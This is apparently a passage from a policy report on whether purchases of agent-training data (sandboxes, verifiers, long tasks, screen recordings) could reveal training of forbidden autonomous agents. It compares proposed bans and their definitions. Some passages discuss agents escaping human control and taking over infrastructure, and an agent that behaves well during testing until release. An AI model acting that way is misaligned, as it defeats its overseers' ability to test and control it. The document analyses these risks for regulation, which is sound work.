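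| Model and what it sees | 4 actions | 8 actions | 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, untrained, all tables | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on 4 actions, all tables | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Trained on 4 actions, only the table it needs next | not reported | 20 | 18 |
| Trained separately at each length, all tables | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 27 billion parameters, untrained, all tables | not reported | 19 | 16 |

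A model trained on short jobs failed almost completely on jobs four times as long when it could see every table. But once the software hid the contents of the other tables, the same model did at least as well as models trained on longer jobs. This suggests that it had learned the actions but struggled to find the relevant information among everything its earlier steps had produced. A developer could reduce that difficulty somewhat by changing the software around the model, without buying longer tasks.

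The help was unrealistically good, because the software had access to the correct next action and kept its table visible. The jobs were artificial, and one of the two proposed calls was always correct. The 27-billion-parameter model differed from the small one in more than size, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The result shows that a model can complete 16-action jobs without special training on them, which weakens the inference that a buyer who orders short tasks has a model that can only handle short tasks.

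In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) varied how much of each command-line recording an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from. They cut off the same recordings at four different lengths and gave the model eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench.

| Recordings cut at | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Training time |
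|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 24 | 78 | 10 hours |
| 8,192 tokens | 25 | 97 | 22 hours |
| 12,288 tokens | 29 | 111 | 35 hours |
| 16,384 tokens | 26 | 110 | 51 hours |

Models trained on the shortest recordings tended to stop too early, while those trained on the longest kept working when they no longer needed to. Longer recordings helped up to about 12,000 tokens, partly because the later parts of a recording show how to recover from errors.

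Which long recordings the model trained on also mattered. Dang and colleagues first trained it on short openings, then on only the half of the longer continuations to which it already assigned fairly high probability. It then succeeded in 122 attempts, compared with 110 after training on all the full-length recordings. The model was small and learned only by imitation, and 16,000 tokens is short compared with Mercor's longest attempts. A larger model trained by RL might keep benefiting from recordings well beyond that length.

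No experiment described here compared long purchased tasks with short ones for training models to do day-long work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines as tasks grow. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) argues that larger models or longer recordings alone are unlikely to fix failures on long tasks. The evidence suggests that practice near the intended length usually helps, but that a developer can get much of the benefit by joining short tasks, choosing a few recordings well, or managing what the model sees.

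### What a threshold would catch, and for how long

If a monitor flagged every order in which the typical task would take a skilled person more than four hours, it would catch the hypothetical order for 300 day-long tasks in a simulated company. It would probably also catch many sets of freelance projects, including some bought by makers of design or animation tools.

It would probably miss Mercor's tasks, which made a model much better at professional work but seem to take only one or two hours. It would also miss chains that a developer builds from short problems. A vendor could also divide a day-long job into eight one-hour tasks, each starting from the saved end state of the previous one, and the buyer could put them back together. To catch this, a monitor would have to check whether the tasks in an order share files, accounts and a project.

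A threshold based on tool calls would produce different errors. Six of the eight models that Vidgen and colleagues tested averaged fewer than 50 calls per office task, while a session with Cursor's coding assistant takes perhaps 50 turns. A limit of 50 calls could flag a coding product and let through an order for general office work. Skilled-human time is the better measure for a tools-only rule because it reflects how much work the model takes over, however the model does it.

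Any fixed limit would also become outdated, because in RL a model learns nothing from a task it always completes. As the model improves, the developer has to replace old tasks with harder ones, which are often longer. This applies to a coding assistant as much as to a general agent. Based on Erdil and colleagues' figures, a limit of 100,000 tokens would have matched the average new training task in August 2025, but if transcripts kept growing fivefold a year, it would be a fifth of the average one year later.

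Human time has the same problem. Sinha and colleagues cite METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, as finding that the length of software tasks a leading model can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If tasks in lawful coding products grew at even the slower rate, one-hour tasks would take more than three hours within a year, and a four-hour threshold would soon flag ordinary orders.

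A regulator could instead compare each order with recent purchases for permitted products of the same kind, and ask for an explanation when the order's tasks are several times longer. The regulator would need to see lawful orders as well as suspicious ones, and to keep updating the comparison. Developers of forbidden agents could also raise the typical task length by labeling some of their orders as purchases for a coding product.

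## Recorded computer use

A developer who wants a model to do office work can buy tasks for it to practise, or recordings of people doing the work. A computer-use trace records the screen contents, clicks and keystrokes as a person does a job in ordinary software, such as a browser or a spreadsheet.

### One trace

In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, an example task reads: "In the "Features" slide, insert a table with 5 rows and 2 columns." A trace of someone doing this might look like the following invented record, which leaves out all but one of the steps:

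```
{
  "instruction": "In the 'Features' slide, insert a table
                  with 5 rows and 2 columns.",
  "steps": [
    {"time": "00:00:07.412",
     "screen": "frame_0206.png",
     "elements": [{"role": "menu item", "name": "Table...",
                   "box": [412, 96, 498, 118]}],
     "intention": "The Insert menu is open, so I need
                   its Table entry.",
     "action": "click(455, 107)"}
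  ],
  "outcome": "success"
}
```

The screen is a picture, and the action is a click at given pixel coordinates. The list of elements comes from the accessibility tree, a description of buttons, menus and text boxes that operating systems provide for screen readers. On a website, the list can also come from the structure of the page. Many newer models use only the picture.

The time of each action matters most when the recording is a video. For *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded screens at 30 frames a second and logged each click and keystroke to the millisecond, so a model could also learn how the pointer moves between clicks.

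People don't usually explain their clicks as they work, so a language model often adds the reasons afterwards. Nayak and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the recorded steps, and it wrote an average of 497 words about each step, covering what was on the screen, why the person acted and what happened next. The record of whether the task succeeded can come from the person, a verifier or the model that did the task, though the model's own report is the weakest evidence.

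### From recording to training steps

A raw recording of one task can contain thousands of events, most of them pointer movements. Wang and colleagues reduce these with fixed rules that keep only the start and end of each pointer movement, merge single key presses into typed text, and turn Ctrl followed by C into one copy command. After this, the average recording has 18.6 steps.

The software then pairs each action with a picture of the screen. For each click, it goes back to before the pointer started moving and takes the last frame that looks different, because a frame from the instant of the click would reveal where to click by showing the pointer already on the right button. In the invented record, the picture comes from about half a second before the click. The software also pairs a final frame with an action that ends the task, so that the model learns when to stop.

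Each step of a recording then becomes a separate training example. *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProCUA-SFT, an NVIDIA dataset in which each example contains the instruction, up to three recent screenshots and a summary of older steps. From these, the model learned to produce the next piece of reasoning and the next action. The 93,000 recordings became 3.1 million examples. A vendor could honestly put either number on an invoice, so a monitor should ask for the number of recordings and their total running time.

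### The main public sets

| Public set | Recordings | Who did the tasks | System | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet, from Wang and colleagues | 22,625 | people | Windows (12,000), macOS (5,000), Ubuntu Linux (5,000) | over 140 applications and 190 websites |
| PC Agent-E | 312 | two people | Windows | several applications |
| ScaleCUA | about 19,000 | people and models | several | not reported |
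| VideoCUA, from Nayak and colleagues | about 10,000 | people | desktop | 87 applications |
| ProCUA-SFT | 93,000 | a model | Linux | 2,484 combinations of applications |

The number of recordings is a poor measure of how much work they cover. VideoCUA has about 55 hours of video, or about 20 seconds per task. According to *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025), two people made the 312 recordings in PC Agent-E in a day, spending about three minutes on each.

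The public sets also leave out some of what their makers recorded. Wang and colleagues trained two of their models on 41,428 recordings. The Chinese AI company Moonshot produced the Ubuntu recordings itself and released only 5,000 of them.

### What training on traces changed

Most of these results come from OSWorld, a test with 369 tasks on real desktops, or its corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. He et al. used their own revision of a Windows test.

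| Training material | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet and other recordings, with written reasoning, plus other data | Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | OSWorld-Verified | 5.0% | 45.0% |
| 312 recordings, with written reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | Windows test | 14.9% | 17.2% |
| The same 312, plus actions suggested by Claude | Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | Windows test | 14.9% | 36.0% |
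| AgentNet, one pass | UI-TARS-1.5, 7 billion | OSWorld | 26.3% | 8–10% |
| ProCUA-SFT, one pass | UI-TARS-1.5, 7 billion | OSWorld | 26.3% | 45.0% |

Recordings of people were not enough by themselves. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on about 27,000 recordings without written reasoning, it completed 4.4 percent of OSWorld tasks. A model trained on the same number of recordings with reasoning added completed 18.5 percent. The 45 percent result in the table also required a larger model, labelled screenshots, general text and 8,000 attempts by other AI systems, so it doesn't measure the value of the recordings alone.

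He and colleagues expanded their 312 recordings into 27,000 examples by showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet the screen at each step and asking it for nine other reasonable actions, which took about three hours. Having Claude do a similar amount of work itself took about 900 hours and gave a score of only 26.2 percent. A buyer can therefore build a much larger training set from a small order of human recordings.

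Jung and colleagues blame their AgentNet result on short tasks, too little work across applications, and mistakes by the people recorded. The result seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that adding more AgentNet recordings kept improving their models, even when the additions came from a different operating system. The training method probably explains some of the difference. Jung and colleagues gave an already trained screen agent one pass through AgentNet, while Wang and colleagues mixed the recordings with other kinds of data. The model trained on ProCUA-SFT also had an advantage on the OSWorld test because some of its training tasks began from the test's own example setups.

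Jung and colleagues also tested whether training on a variety of applications helps. They chose training examples from the same pool in four ways and trained for about 700 updates each time. Spreading the examples evenly across combinations of applications gave a score of 30.9 percent, compared with 27.3 percent without such selection. They conclude that this kind of breadth matters most, but the evidence is fairly thin because spreading the examples across both application combinations and types of action gave only 25.5 percent.

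### Traces on sale and traces made in-house

Scale AI sells a dataset called "CUA Professional Office", which contains recordings of professionals doing real work in office applications. Its catalogue lists the dataset separately from tool-use, coding and environment products, but gives no size or price. Customers can order additions, such as custom tasks or new fields of work. A monitor would learn more from a request to extend the dataset from spreadsheets to legal, medical and payroll software than from a purchase of the standard version.

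A buyer of cloned websites can record its own traces while its models train on the sites. Kourabi and Patel report that developers keep the logs of earlier attempts and reuse them in later training. A single purchase of cloned websites could therefore produce new traces for years.

Large companies can also record their own staff. In April 2026, Meta began collecting mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots from employees in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*. The software ran on approved work applications and websites. A Meta spokesman, quoted in News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*, said its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. The company gave menus and keyboard shortcuts as examples of what its models handled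 poorly, but recordings of daily work could also capture whole tasks that span several programs.

In June, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Meta would pause the programme after some of the collected data became too widely available inside the company. It had not restarted by October, according to *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*, a newsletter that cites Business Insider. If the programme had continued, Meta could have collected a very large number of traces without buying any.

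AI developers are also buying records of work that contain no clicks. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* describes Google's proposed $10 million purchase of data from Spirit Airlines, a defunct carrier whose archive held about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. Unlike the public traces, such an archive can contain jobs that took several people weeks, though it can't teach a model where to click. A maker of a search or email-drafting tool might want the same archive.

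### What a trace adds to function-calling data

A model trained on screen recordings doesn't need a list of functions like the one in the Lisbon weather record, which limited the model to two. Wang and colleagues' models use 12 actions, such as clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and waiting. These actions work in almost any program built for people, even if the program's maker never provided functions for an AI model. A monitor can't work out the limits of such a model from its list of actions, because the same click can open a calendar or approve a payment.

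The skill also carries over somewhat to unfamiliar systems. He and colleagues trained a model only on Windows recordings, and its success rate on feasible Linux tasks rose from 4.4 to 10.9 percent. That is still low, so a buyer that wants reliable work in many programs has reason to pay for recordings from many programs.

Makers of permitted products may want screen data too. Someone who can't use a mouse might ask an accessibility aid to open the second attachment in an email. The aid has to find the attachment in whatever mail program the person uses, so its maker needs examples from many applications. Each request may take only one or two actions, so labelled screenshots might be enough. *DeskForge* (2026) compares nine collections of screen data, six of which contain no recorded transitions from one screen to the next.

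Labelled screenshots don't rule out agent training either, because a developer of general agents would have good reason to buy screenshots that teach a model to find buttons. When Nayak and colleagues had people check the predictions of Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, it had chosen the right kind of action 86 percent of the time but the right place on the screen only 52 percent.

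A software-testing company might need long recordings of people using its own product, including their mistakes. An insurer might want hundreds of recordings of staff filling in the same claim form. In both cases, the recorded work can be long but should stay within one program or a few related ones.

Traces and screen tasks, like verifiers, are also useful for measuring agents. Wang and colleagues set aside 100 recordings as a test, in which a program compares a model's next action with actions known to be correct. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers more than 30,000 automatically checkable screen tasks through software that supports testing, RL and supervised fine-tuning.

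Recordings of whole jobs across many unrelated applications are harder to explain as purchases for any of these products, so they should be better evidence of general agent training than screen data alone.

A monitor would have to look at the whole order to judge its breadth. Jung and colleagues examined 34,854 of their recordings and found that 73.9 percent used only one application. A few samples from a set like this could easily look like training data for a spreadsheet assistant, even though the full set covers a wide range of office software.

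XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives an idea of what to look for in recordings of whole jobs. The test's 108 tasks take a person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld, and involve an average of 2.44 applications or services. In one task, an agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the right amount among receipts, checking it against email and bank records, and responding to a message that arrives partway through. When the test came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 20.6 percent, compared with its earlier 83.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified. The agents could mostly operate the software, but they lost track of instructions, missed new information and failed to check their work.

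Short recordings may do little to correct those failures. Over 90 percent of the recordings He and colleagues used had no more than 15 steps. Their model's score on the Windows test rose when they raised the limit per attempt from 15 steps to 30, but fell from 36.0 to 31.4 percent when they raised it to 50. The model often failed to detect that it had finished, then undid its own work. He and colleagues suggest adding longer recordings or explicitly training the model to recognize when to stop. Developers of agents for long tasks therefore have a reason to order recordings of whole jobs.

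### Agents without purchased traces

The developer may not need to buy any recordings, because a model can make them. For ProCUA-SFT, Jung and colleagues loaded real spreadsheets and presentations onto virtual desktops and had the freely available model Kimi K2.5 invent tasks for them. On some desktops, Kimi also checked that a task was possible, for example that the necessary file existed. Kimi then did the tasks while software recorded each step. NVIDIA used some of the results to train its own model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The method needs no human recordings, but it does need many virtual computers and a capable model to start from.

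An agent can also avoid much of the screen work by using code. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent for OSWorld 2.0 that clicks and types when it needs to, but can also run commands to inspect files and process long documents. Such an agent could read a thousand invoices without opening each one in a window. Some agents don't use the screen at all. Mercor's trained models, for example, worked on consulting, banking and law tasks through files and commands. A developer could train an agent like this for a wide range of office jobs without buying any screen recordings.

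## Lawful buyers of the same material, and how the rule decides who is lawful

Stateful sandboxes, verifiers, long tasks and screen recordings all have uses that a tools-only rule might permit. Who buys the material determines how often a monitor would encounter those uses. Whether a buyer is lawful depends on how the rule defines the system it forbids, and the published definitions differ on whether they cover even ordinary products such as coding agents.

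### The large laboratories

Kourabi and Patel describe how three of the largest buyers shop for environments, though they present much of this as their own belief.

Anthropic buys from many vendors and is often a new environment company's first customer. It offers these companies an exclusive contract and sometimes advice on how to build the product. Kourabi and Patel think it wants a crowded market in which vendors compete on price and their investors cover part of the cost. It has mainly bought material for code, but is now adding other subjects, including biology.

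OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data in total, because it is improving many products at once. These include ChatGPT Agent, which is trained on cloned websites, and a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and benefited from large amounts of mathematics and code. OpenAI then pools data from all these programmes for mid-training, when a model goes back to predicting text before its final training. A website bought for an agent can therefore improve an ordinary chatbot, and a monitor could not assign the purchase to one product.

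At Google DeepMind, researchers in separate teams decide what to buy, mostly for coding, computer use and machine-learning work, so two orders from Google may be unrelated.

Some material reaches the laboratories through partnerships. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's work with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's work with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. They think the partners probably help create environments or tasks. The accounts might then show a commercial partnership but no order for data.

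### Companies with one product or one workflow

Makers of coding products such as Cursor and Windsurf can train competitive models without a large laboratory's budget, which Kourabi and Patel attribute to user data. Much of the data these companies use doesn't come from vendors, but their purchases would look like purchases for agent training.

Companies that adapt an open model to their own work are a newer group of buyers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced a funding round, Mercor's chief executive Brendan Foody (2026) reports that big technology companies, developers of open models, makers of AI applications and Fortune 500 companies now use what Mercor built for the leading laboratories. He gives no customer numbers, so his account is evidence that such buyers exist but not of how common they are.

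Foody says a company typically tests models on its own work, then trains an open model to cut costs, and later trains models for its customers. The training has to cover how people in a profession do a task and how the company itself does it, including its systems, policies and standards. An order for an insurer's claims department should therefore contain that insurer's forms and approval limits. These details suggest a narrow purpose but don't prove it, because general developers can also want one company's records, as Google's proposed purchase of the Spirit Airlines archive shows.

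Many companies hire another firm to do the training. Kourabi and Patel name RunRL and Osmosis, two small startups, and Applied Compute and Adaptive ML, whose founders are experienced researchers. These firms often start from a small Qwen model and train it for a single job, such as extracting figures from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI sells a similar service, but Kourabi and Patel believe it is unstable and say startups charge about a fifth as much, often at a loss.

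Firms that train models for clients complicate adding up a buyer's orders over a year. A firm making 50 narrow models for 50 clients might buy tasks in accounting, law, logistics and medicine, and its combined orders would resemble those of a company building one general office agent. The monitor would need to know which tasks went into which model. The same applies to a large laboratory that trains custom models for its clients, since only the laboratory's name would appear on the invoice.

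### Testers and researchers

Government institutes and independent evaluators would be lawful buyers under almost any tools-only rule, because they test systems that other people built. They need much the same material. METR, for example, needs long tasks with known human completion times, whether it buys or writes them.

The closest look at what testers want comes from a vendor, Mechanize. In its *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, the engineer Stephen Yang explains that a test case has the same parts as a training task and differs mainly in how a laboratory uses it. Training software learns slowly from each task, so a laboratory buys many cheap ones. A researcher choosing between training methods can learn a lot from a few good tasks, so a laboratory will pay more for each.

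Some of the longest and most expensive tasks on the market may therefore be for testing. In one of Mechanize's own tests, a model has 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. A monitor that flagged orders by task length or price per task would tend to flag orders for tests like this one.

Laboratories run such tests constantly. Ege Erdil, Mechanize's chief technology officer, says a laboratory may have hundreds of unreleased versions for each model it releases, and may run a task dozens of times on one version to detect a small change. He also thinks a task far beyond current models makes a poor test, because every model scores zero. A buyer of tests may therefore want evidence that current models can sometimes succeed, so a minimum pass rate is somewhat weaker evidence of RL.

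A wide range of tasks is also weak evidence that a buyer is training an autonomous agent. Kourabi and Patel describe GDPval, an OpenAI test with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. Many of the tasks would take a person several hours. A specification for that test would be very hard to distinguish from one for training a general office agent, except perhaps by the number of tasks.

Academic groups both test and train agents. Their budgets are small, so they have reason to use free collections or make their own material, as in the LIMI experiment. Their research may matter more to a monitor than their purchases, because anyone can use the datasets they publish.

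### Ten or twenty requests for training to one for testing

The startup employee who spoke to Barber and Denain estimated that requests for RL are 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. This seems to be the only available figure on how buyers divide between training and testing. If those were the only two kinds of request, about 5 to 9 percent would be for testing.

This is one person's estimate for one company, and it counts requests, not signed orders or money. Testing could be a larger share of spending if buyers pay much more per test task, or a smaller share if they buy far fewer test tasks.

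The ratio also doesn't separate lawful from unlawful purposes. RL for a spreadsheet assistant, a coding product or a single company's invoices would all fall on its larger side. The estimate suggests only that a buyer who claims to be testing is claiming a fairly unusual purpose, at least if the buyer isn't known as a tester.

### What the seller knows

A vendor may not be able to settle the question by asking its customers. Most environment startups have fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers, according to Kourabi and Patel, so they should know those customers well, but they often don't know how the customers use what they buy. The founder who spoke to Barber and Denain, for example, couldn't say how customers divided their use between RL and example trajectories.

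Suppose a laboratory buys 400 invoice-processing tasks. In March, it uses them for RL. In June, it saves the successful attempts and trains a smaller model to imitate them. By September, its models pass nearly all the tasks, so it keeps 50 to check that later versions haven't become worse. The vendor made one delivery and may not know about any of these uses. Barber and Denain expect such uses to change as training methods do, and one of their interviewees thought that generating example data would become a more important reason to design environments. A customer's declaration of purpose would describe only its plans when it placed the order.

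Some sellers know even less, because they mainly supply workers. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI runs a private platform called Feather for its contractors' data. If a recruitment firm supplies 200 accountants and the laboratory designs the tasks itself, the firm's invoice might list only the accountants' hours.

Buyers seem to think their orders reveal something about their work. Several laboratories largely stopped buying from Scale AI after Meta absorbed most of it. Kourabi and Patel attribute this to a wish to keep Meta from seeing which data the laboratories wanted most. Competitors may learn from an order that a laboratory is working on payroll or web browsing, but an inspector enforcing a tools-only rule has to find out more specifically whether the finished system will be one the rule forbids.

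### Three ways to define the forbidden system

Several researchers have described the systems they would restrict.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. It defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm that its makers designed to produce plans, and that prefers one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a goal better over a long period. "Sufficiently capable" refers to the ability to escape human control and take over infrastructure. Michael Cohen told the Center for AI Policy podcast that the central example in current research is an agent trained by RL to pursue distant goals.

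Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and controls on the resources needed to produce these agents. In the interview, Cohen suggested that regulators list dangerous abilities and estimate the resources, such as computing power, and the "training regime" required to reach them. Environments with day-long tasks arguably count as a resource too. If a regulator listed them, developers would have to report their orders without waiting for a monitor to find them.

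In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposes forbidding systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until their makers can guarantee that they are secure. He told TWiT, a technology podcast network, that intelligence means matching or exceeding human performance, generality means working across many fields, and autonomy means pursuing goals independently. A system with only two of these properties would be permitted, although the chapter *Engineering the future* warns that it would need major efforts to manage.

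Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a research programme rather than a prohibition. They want to build "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. A rule based on this idea might permit only non-agentic systems. But they also treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances (what it is able to do). A rule could therefore permit systems below a set limit on agency.

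### Three orders under each definition

Consider three invented orders, all of which include verifiers and stateful sandboxes.

- **A coding agent.** The maker of a programming product buys 3,000 repository tasks, each of which would take a skilled programmer about six hours. It will train a leading model on them.
- **An invoice agent.** A furniture company buys 400 tasks in copies of its own mailbox and accounting program. The model matches each invoice to a purchase, then approves payment or asks a clerk. Each task takes a person 15 minutes, and the company will train a small Qwen model.
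- **An office agent.** A laboratory buys 1,500 tasks from 30 occupations, set in linked mail, payroll, spreadsheet and document programs. Each takes about six hours, and the laboratory will train a leading model.

| Order | No capable long-term planning agents | No system that is autonomous, general and highly intelligent | Only non-agentic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Forbidden if six hours is long and the model is capable enough | Permitted, with careful management | Forbidden |
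| Invoice agent | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Office agent | Forbidden on the same two conditions | Uncertain, depending on the level of intelligence required | Forbidden |

Under Cohen and colleagues' definition, breadth matters only if it helps the system escape control. The coding agent and the office agent practise tasks of the same length with rewards at the end, so either both meet the planning condition or neither does. The coding agent might reach the capability threshold first. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI would need key abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, to free itself, and programming practice is more relevant to these than payroll practice is. An inspector applying this rule would therefore be wrong to treat payroll files as more suspicious than code.

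"Long" also needs a unit. The model might finish six hours of a programmer's work in 40 minutes. The purchase might then be lawful if the law measured clock time, but unlawful if it measured how long a skilled person would take.

Aguirre's definition treats the coding agent differently. A table in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, another chapter of his essay, lists advanced coding assistants and "competent but narrow and controllable agents" as examples of permitted tools. The examples date from 2025, and coding products now work alone for much longer, but a system limited to software would lack generality however long it worked. The invoice agent is even further from the forbidden combination because it is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent.

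Whether the office agent would be lawful depends on which of Aguirre's wordings became law. He defines full artificial general intelligence as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. The best of the Mercor-trained models described earlier completed about 27 percent of a set of office tasks, so an agent with similar ability would be permitted under that wording. A law against systems with "high levels" of all three properties could forbid it much earlier. Under the expert-level threshold, a laboratory could lawfully place the order that most resembles prohibited agent training.

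A rule that permitted only non-agentic systems would forbid all three products, because each one acts to reach a goal. Read strictly, it might also forbid the model that looks up tomorrow's weather in Lisbon. Both hypothetical orders at the start of this report would then be evidence of a violation, and there would be no reason to separate tool-use data from agent data.

If the rule instead set a limit on agency, the invoice agent would rank lowest, since it knows one job and can take few actions. Bengio and colleagues list narrow knowledge, a limited range of actions and short planning horizons as ways to reduce risk. It is less clear how the other two agents would rank, because the office agent knows more subjects but a coding agent with internet access may be able to do more. Bengio and colleagues warn that limiting an agent to acting through the internet is not a severe restriction, since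 hackers do great damage that way and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

Two other proposals leave intelligence out of the test. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would measure and control agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents according to how autonomously they operate. Either approach could cause problems for the furniture company. If its small model processes 2,000 invoices overnight without supervision, the regulator has to decide whether that is one very long sequence of actions or 2,000 short ones.

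### Objections to a ban on long-term planning agents

Cohen accepts that his rule would stop some harmless systems, because testing can't reliably identify the dangerous ones. An agent that recognises a test has an incentive to behave well until its release, and testers who gave it a real opportunity to escape would be taking the risk they meant to measure. He would exempt small models, defined as those trained with less than a certain amount of computing, which he calls a crude measure. The exemption would protect the furniture company but probably not the maker of the coding agent.

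The coding company could reply that its six-hour tasks don't teach long-term planning. In RL, the reward covers a single attempt, so training doesn't reward the model for what happens afterwards. Cohen has proposed Boxed Myopic AI, an agent based on this principle. It works with a person in a sealed room, and its episode ends when the person presses a button to open the door. By the time any information leaves the room, the agent can no longer gain reward from its effects.

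But short tasks alone would not give the company the protection of Cohen's design, which also needs the sealed room. A coding agent connected to the internet can affect the outside world before its reward is decided, so it could have an incentive to interfere with that world even if its goals extended no further than the next six hours.

Cohen's exemption for imitation creates a bigger problem for a tools-only rule. He would permit models that purely imitate people, because he expects them to act no more competently than the people they imitate. A laboratory could then train the office agent on recordings of professionals and sell it lawfully, even though it would do general autonomous work. Cohen can answer that he is trying to prevent a loss of control, not the automation of office jobs. A legislature that wanted to prevent both would have to remove the exemption.

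If the exemption were kept, it would matter who or what made the recordings. In the ProCUA-SFT dataset, a language model did the tasks, so a model that imitated those recordings would not be imitating people directly. Cohen himself calls current chatbots an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and RL. A regulator would have to decide how much RL a model, or the model it learned from, could have had before losing the exemption.

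### Objections to Aguirre's combination of properties

The main weakness of the three-part test is that a developer can buy nearly everything it needs before its system becomes unlawful. The order for the office agent shows its range of occupations and perhaps how much it will work alone, but not how intelligent the trained model will be. Aguirre asks for "enormous care" with systems near the threshold and expects limits on computing power to keep developers from reaching superintelligence. Inspectors would need those limits, or tests of the model, because they could not determine from the order whether the third condition was met.

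A developer could also assemble a general system from narrow ones. It might buy payroll tasks for one model, legal tasks for another and marketing tasks for a third, then write a program that sends each request to the right model. No single order would be for a general agent. Aguirre supports composite systems in which people can monitor and understand how the parts work together, and would allow them to be both general and highly capable if they stayed under strict control.

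Aguirre's definition of control requires people to remain central to the work and make the important decisions themselves. Where the system acts autonomously, its maker must state the probability that it will exceed its limits and give good reason to believe the number. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proofs, but acknowledges that these currently work only for fairly short programs and simple properties. A company selling a large office agent today probably could not give such a guarantee. The agent would then not qualify as one of Aguirre's tools, but it might not meet his definition of a forbidden system either, so a law would have to say what happens to products in between.

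### Objections to permitting only non-agentic AI

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the suggested action and reporting the result. Software could run this loop without a person. A developer might therefore obtain an agent without buying any agent training material, so a rule about training would not be enough. Bengio and colleagues propose combining technical safeguards with security around the system and legal restrictions on its use.

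A broader objection is that customers want products that do things, including the coding and invoice agents above. Bengio and colleagues reply that a non-agentic system could still provide many of the benefits, especially in science, where it could propose experiments for researchers to run. Such a system could plausibly replace some research agents, but the furniture company would still need a clerk to approve its payments.

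Even under this rule, some buyers of agent material would be lawful. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. A company building and testing a guardrail for office work would probably want trajectories of agents doing office jobs well, badly and dishonestly, and a simulated office for producing more.

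## Judging one order on several features

An inspector with legal powers could demand the contract, the specification and a sample of the goods, and check them together for stored state, verifiers, long tasks and screen recordings. Outsiders have much less evidence. Even Forbes and ChinaTalk, which in 2026 investigated American vendors that sell training data to Chinese laboratories, reported few details of any single order.

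### What reporters could see

Forbes reported an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend roughly $500 million a year with American data companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers labelling services broadly, with no separate amount for environments, so most of the money could have gone to either worked examples or simulated offices.

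ChinaTalk found at least nine vendors with Chinese customers. The work and the evidence varied by vendor, and EconoTimes cautions that the list does not show that all nine sold environments. ChinaTalk cites claims by SemiAnalysis and Forbes that Surge sold environments to Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot, and adds its own evidence "possibly indicating" that Tencent was a customer.

Mercor's sale to Alibaba is the most clearly described. ChinaTalk reports, citing data its reporters accessed, that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described communications between Mercor and an Alibaba employee that suggested purchases, but it did not identify the goods. EconoTimes notes that Mercor's September guide identifies no purchase by Alibaba. The model Mercor trained in the guide, Qwen3.5, belongs to Alibaba's Qwen family, but it is an open model that Mercor could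 train without Alibaba's involvement.

The public therefore knows the seller, the buyer and the type of environment. Software-engineering environments usually include a stored project and a set of tests, so an outsider can guess that the order had two of the four features. Both would be useful for training either a coding assistant or an autonomous programmer. The description doesn't include task length, which might have helped to tell the two uses apart.

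Requests can be even vaguer than sales. *The $500M Side Door*, an account of the Forbes investigation in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, describes a request that Tencent had prepared for vendors at a conference in Seoul. The request covered finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. A vendor could have met the cybersecurity part with either a thousand questions and answers or a simulated network in which a model works for a week.

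### How a law might describe the goods

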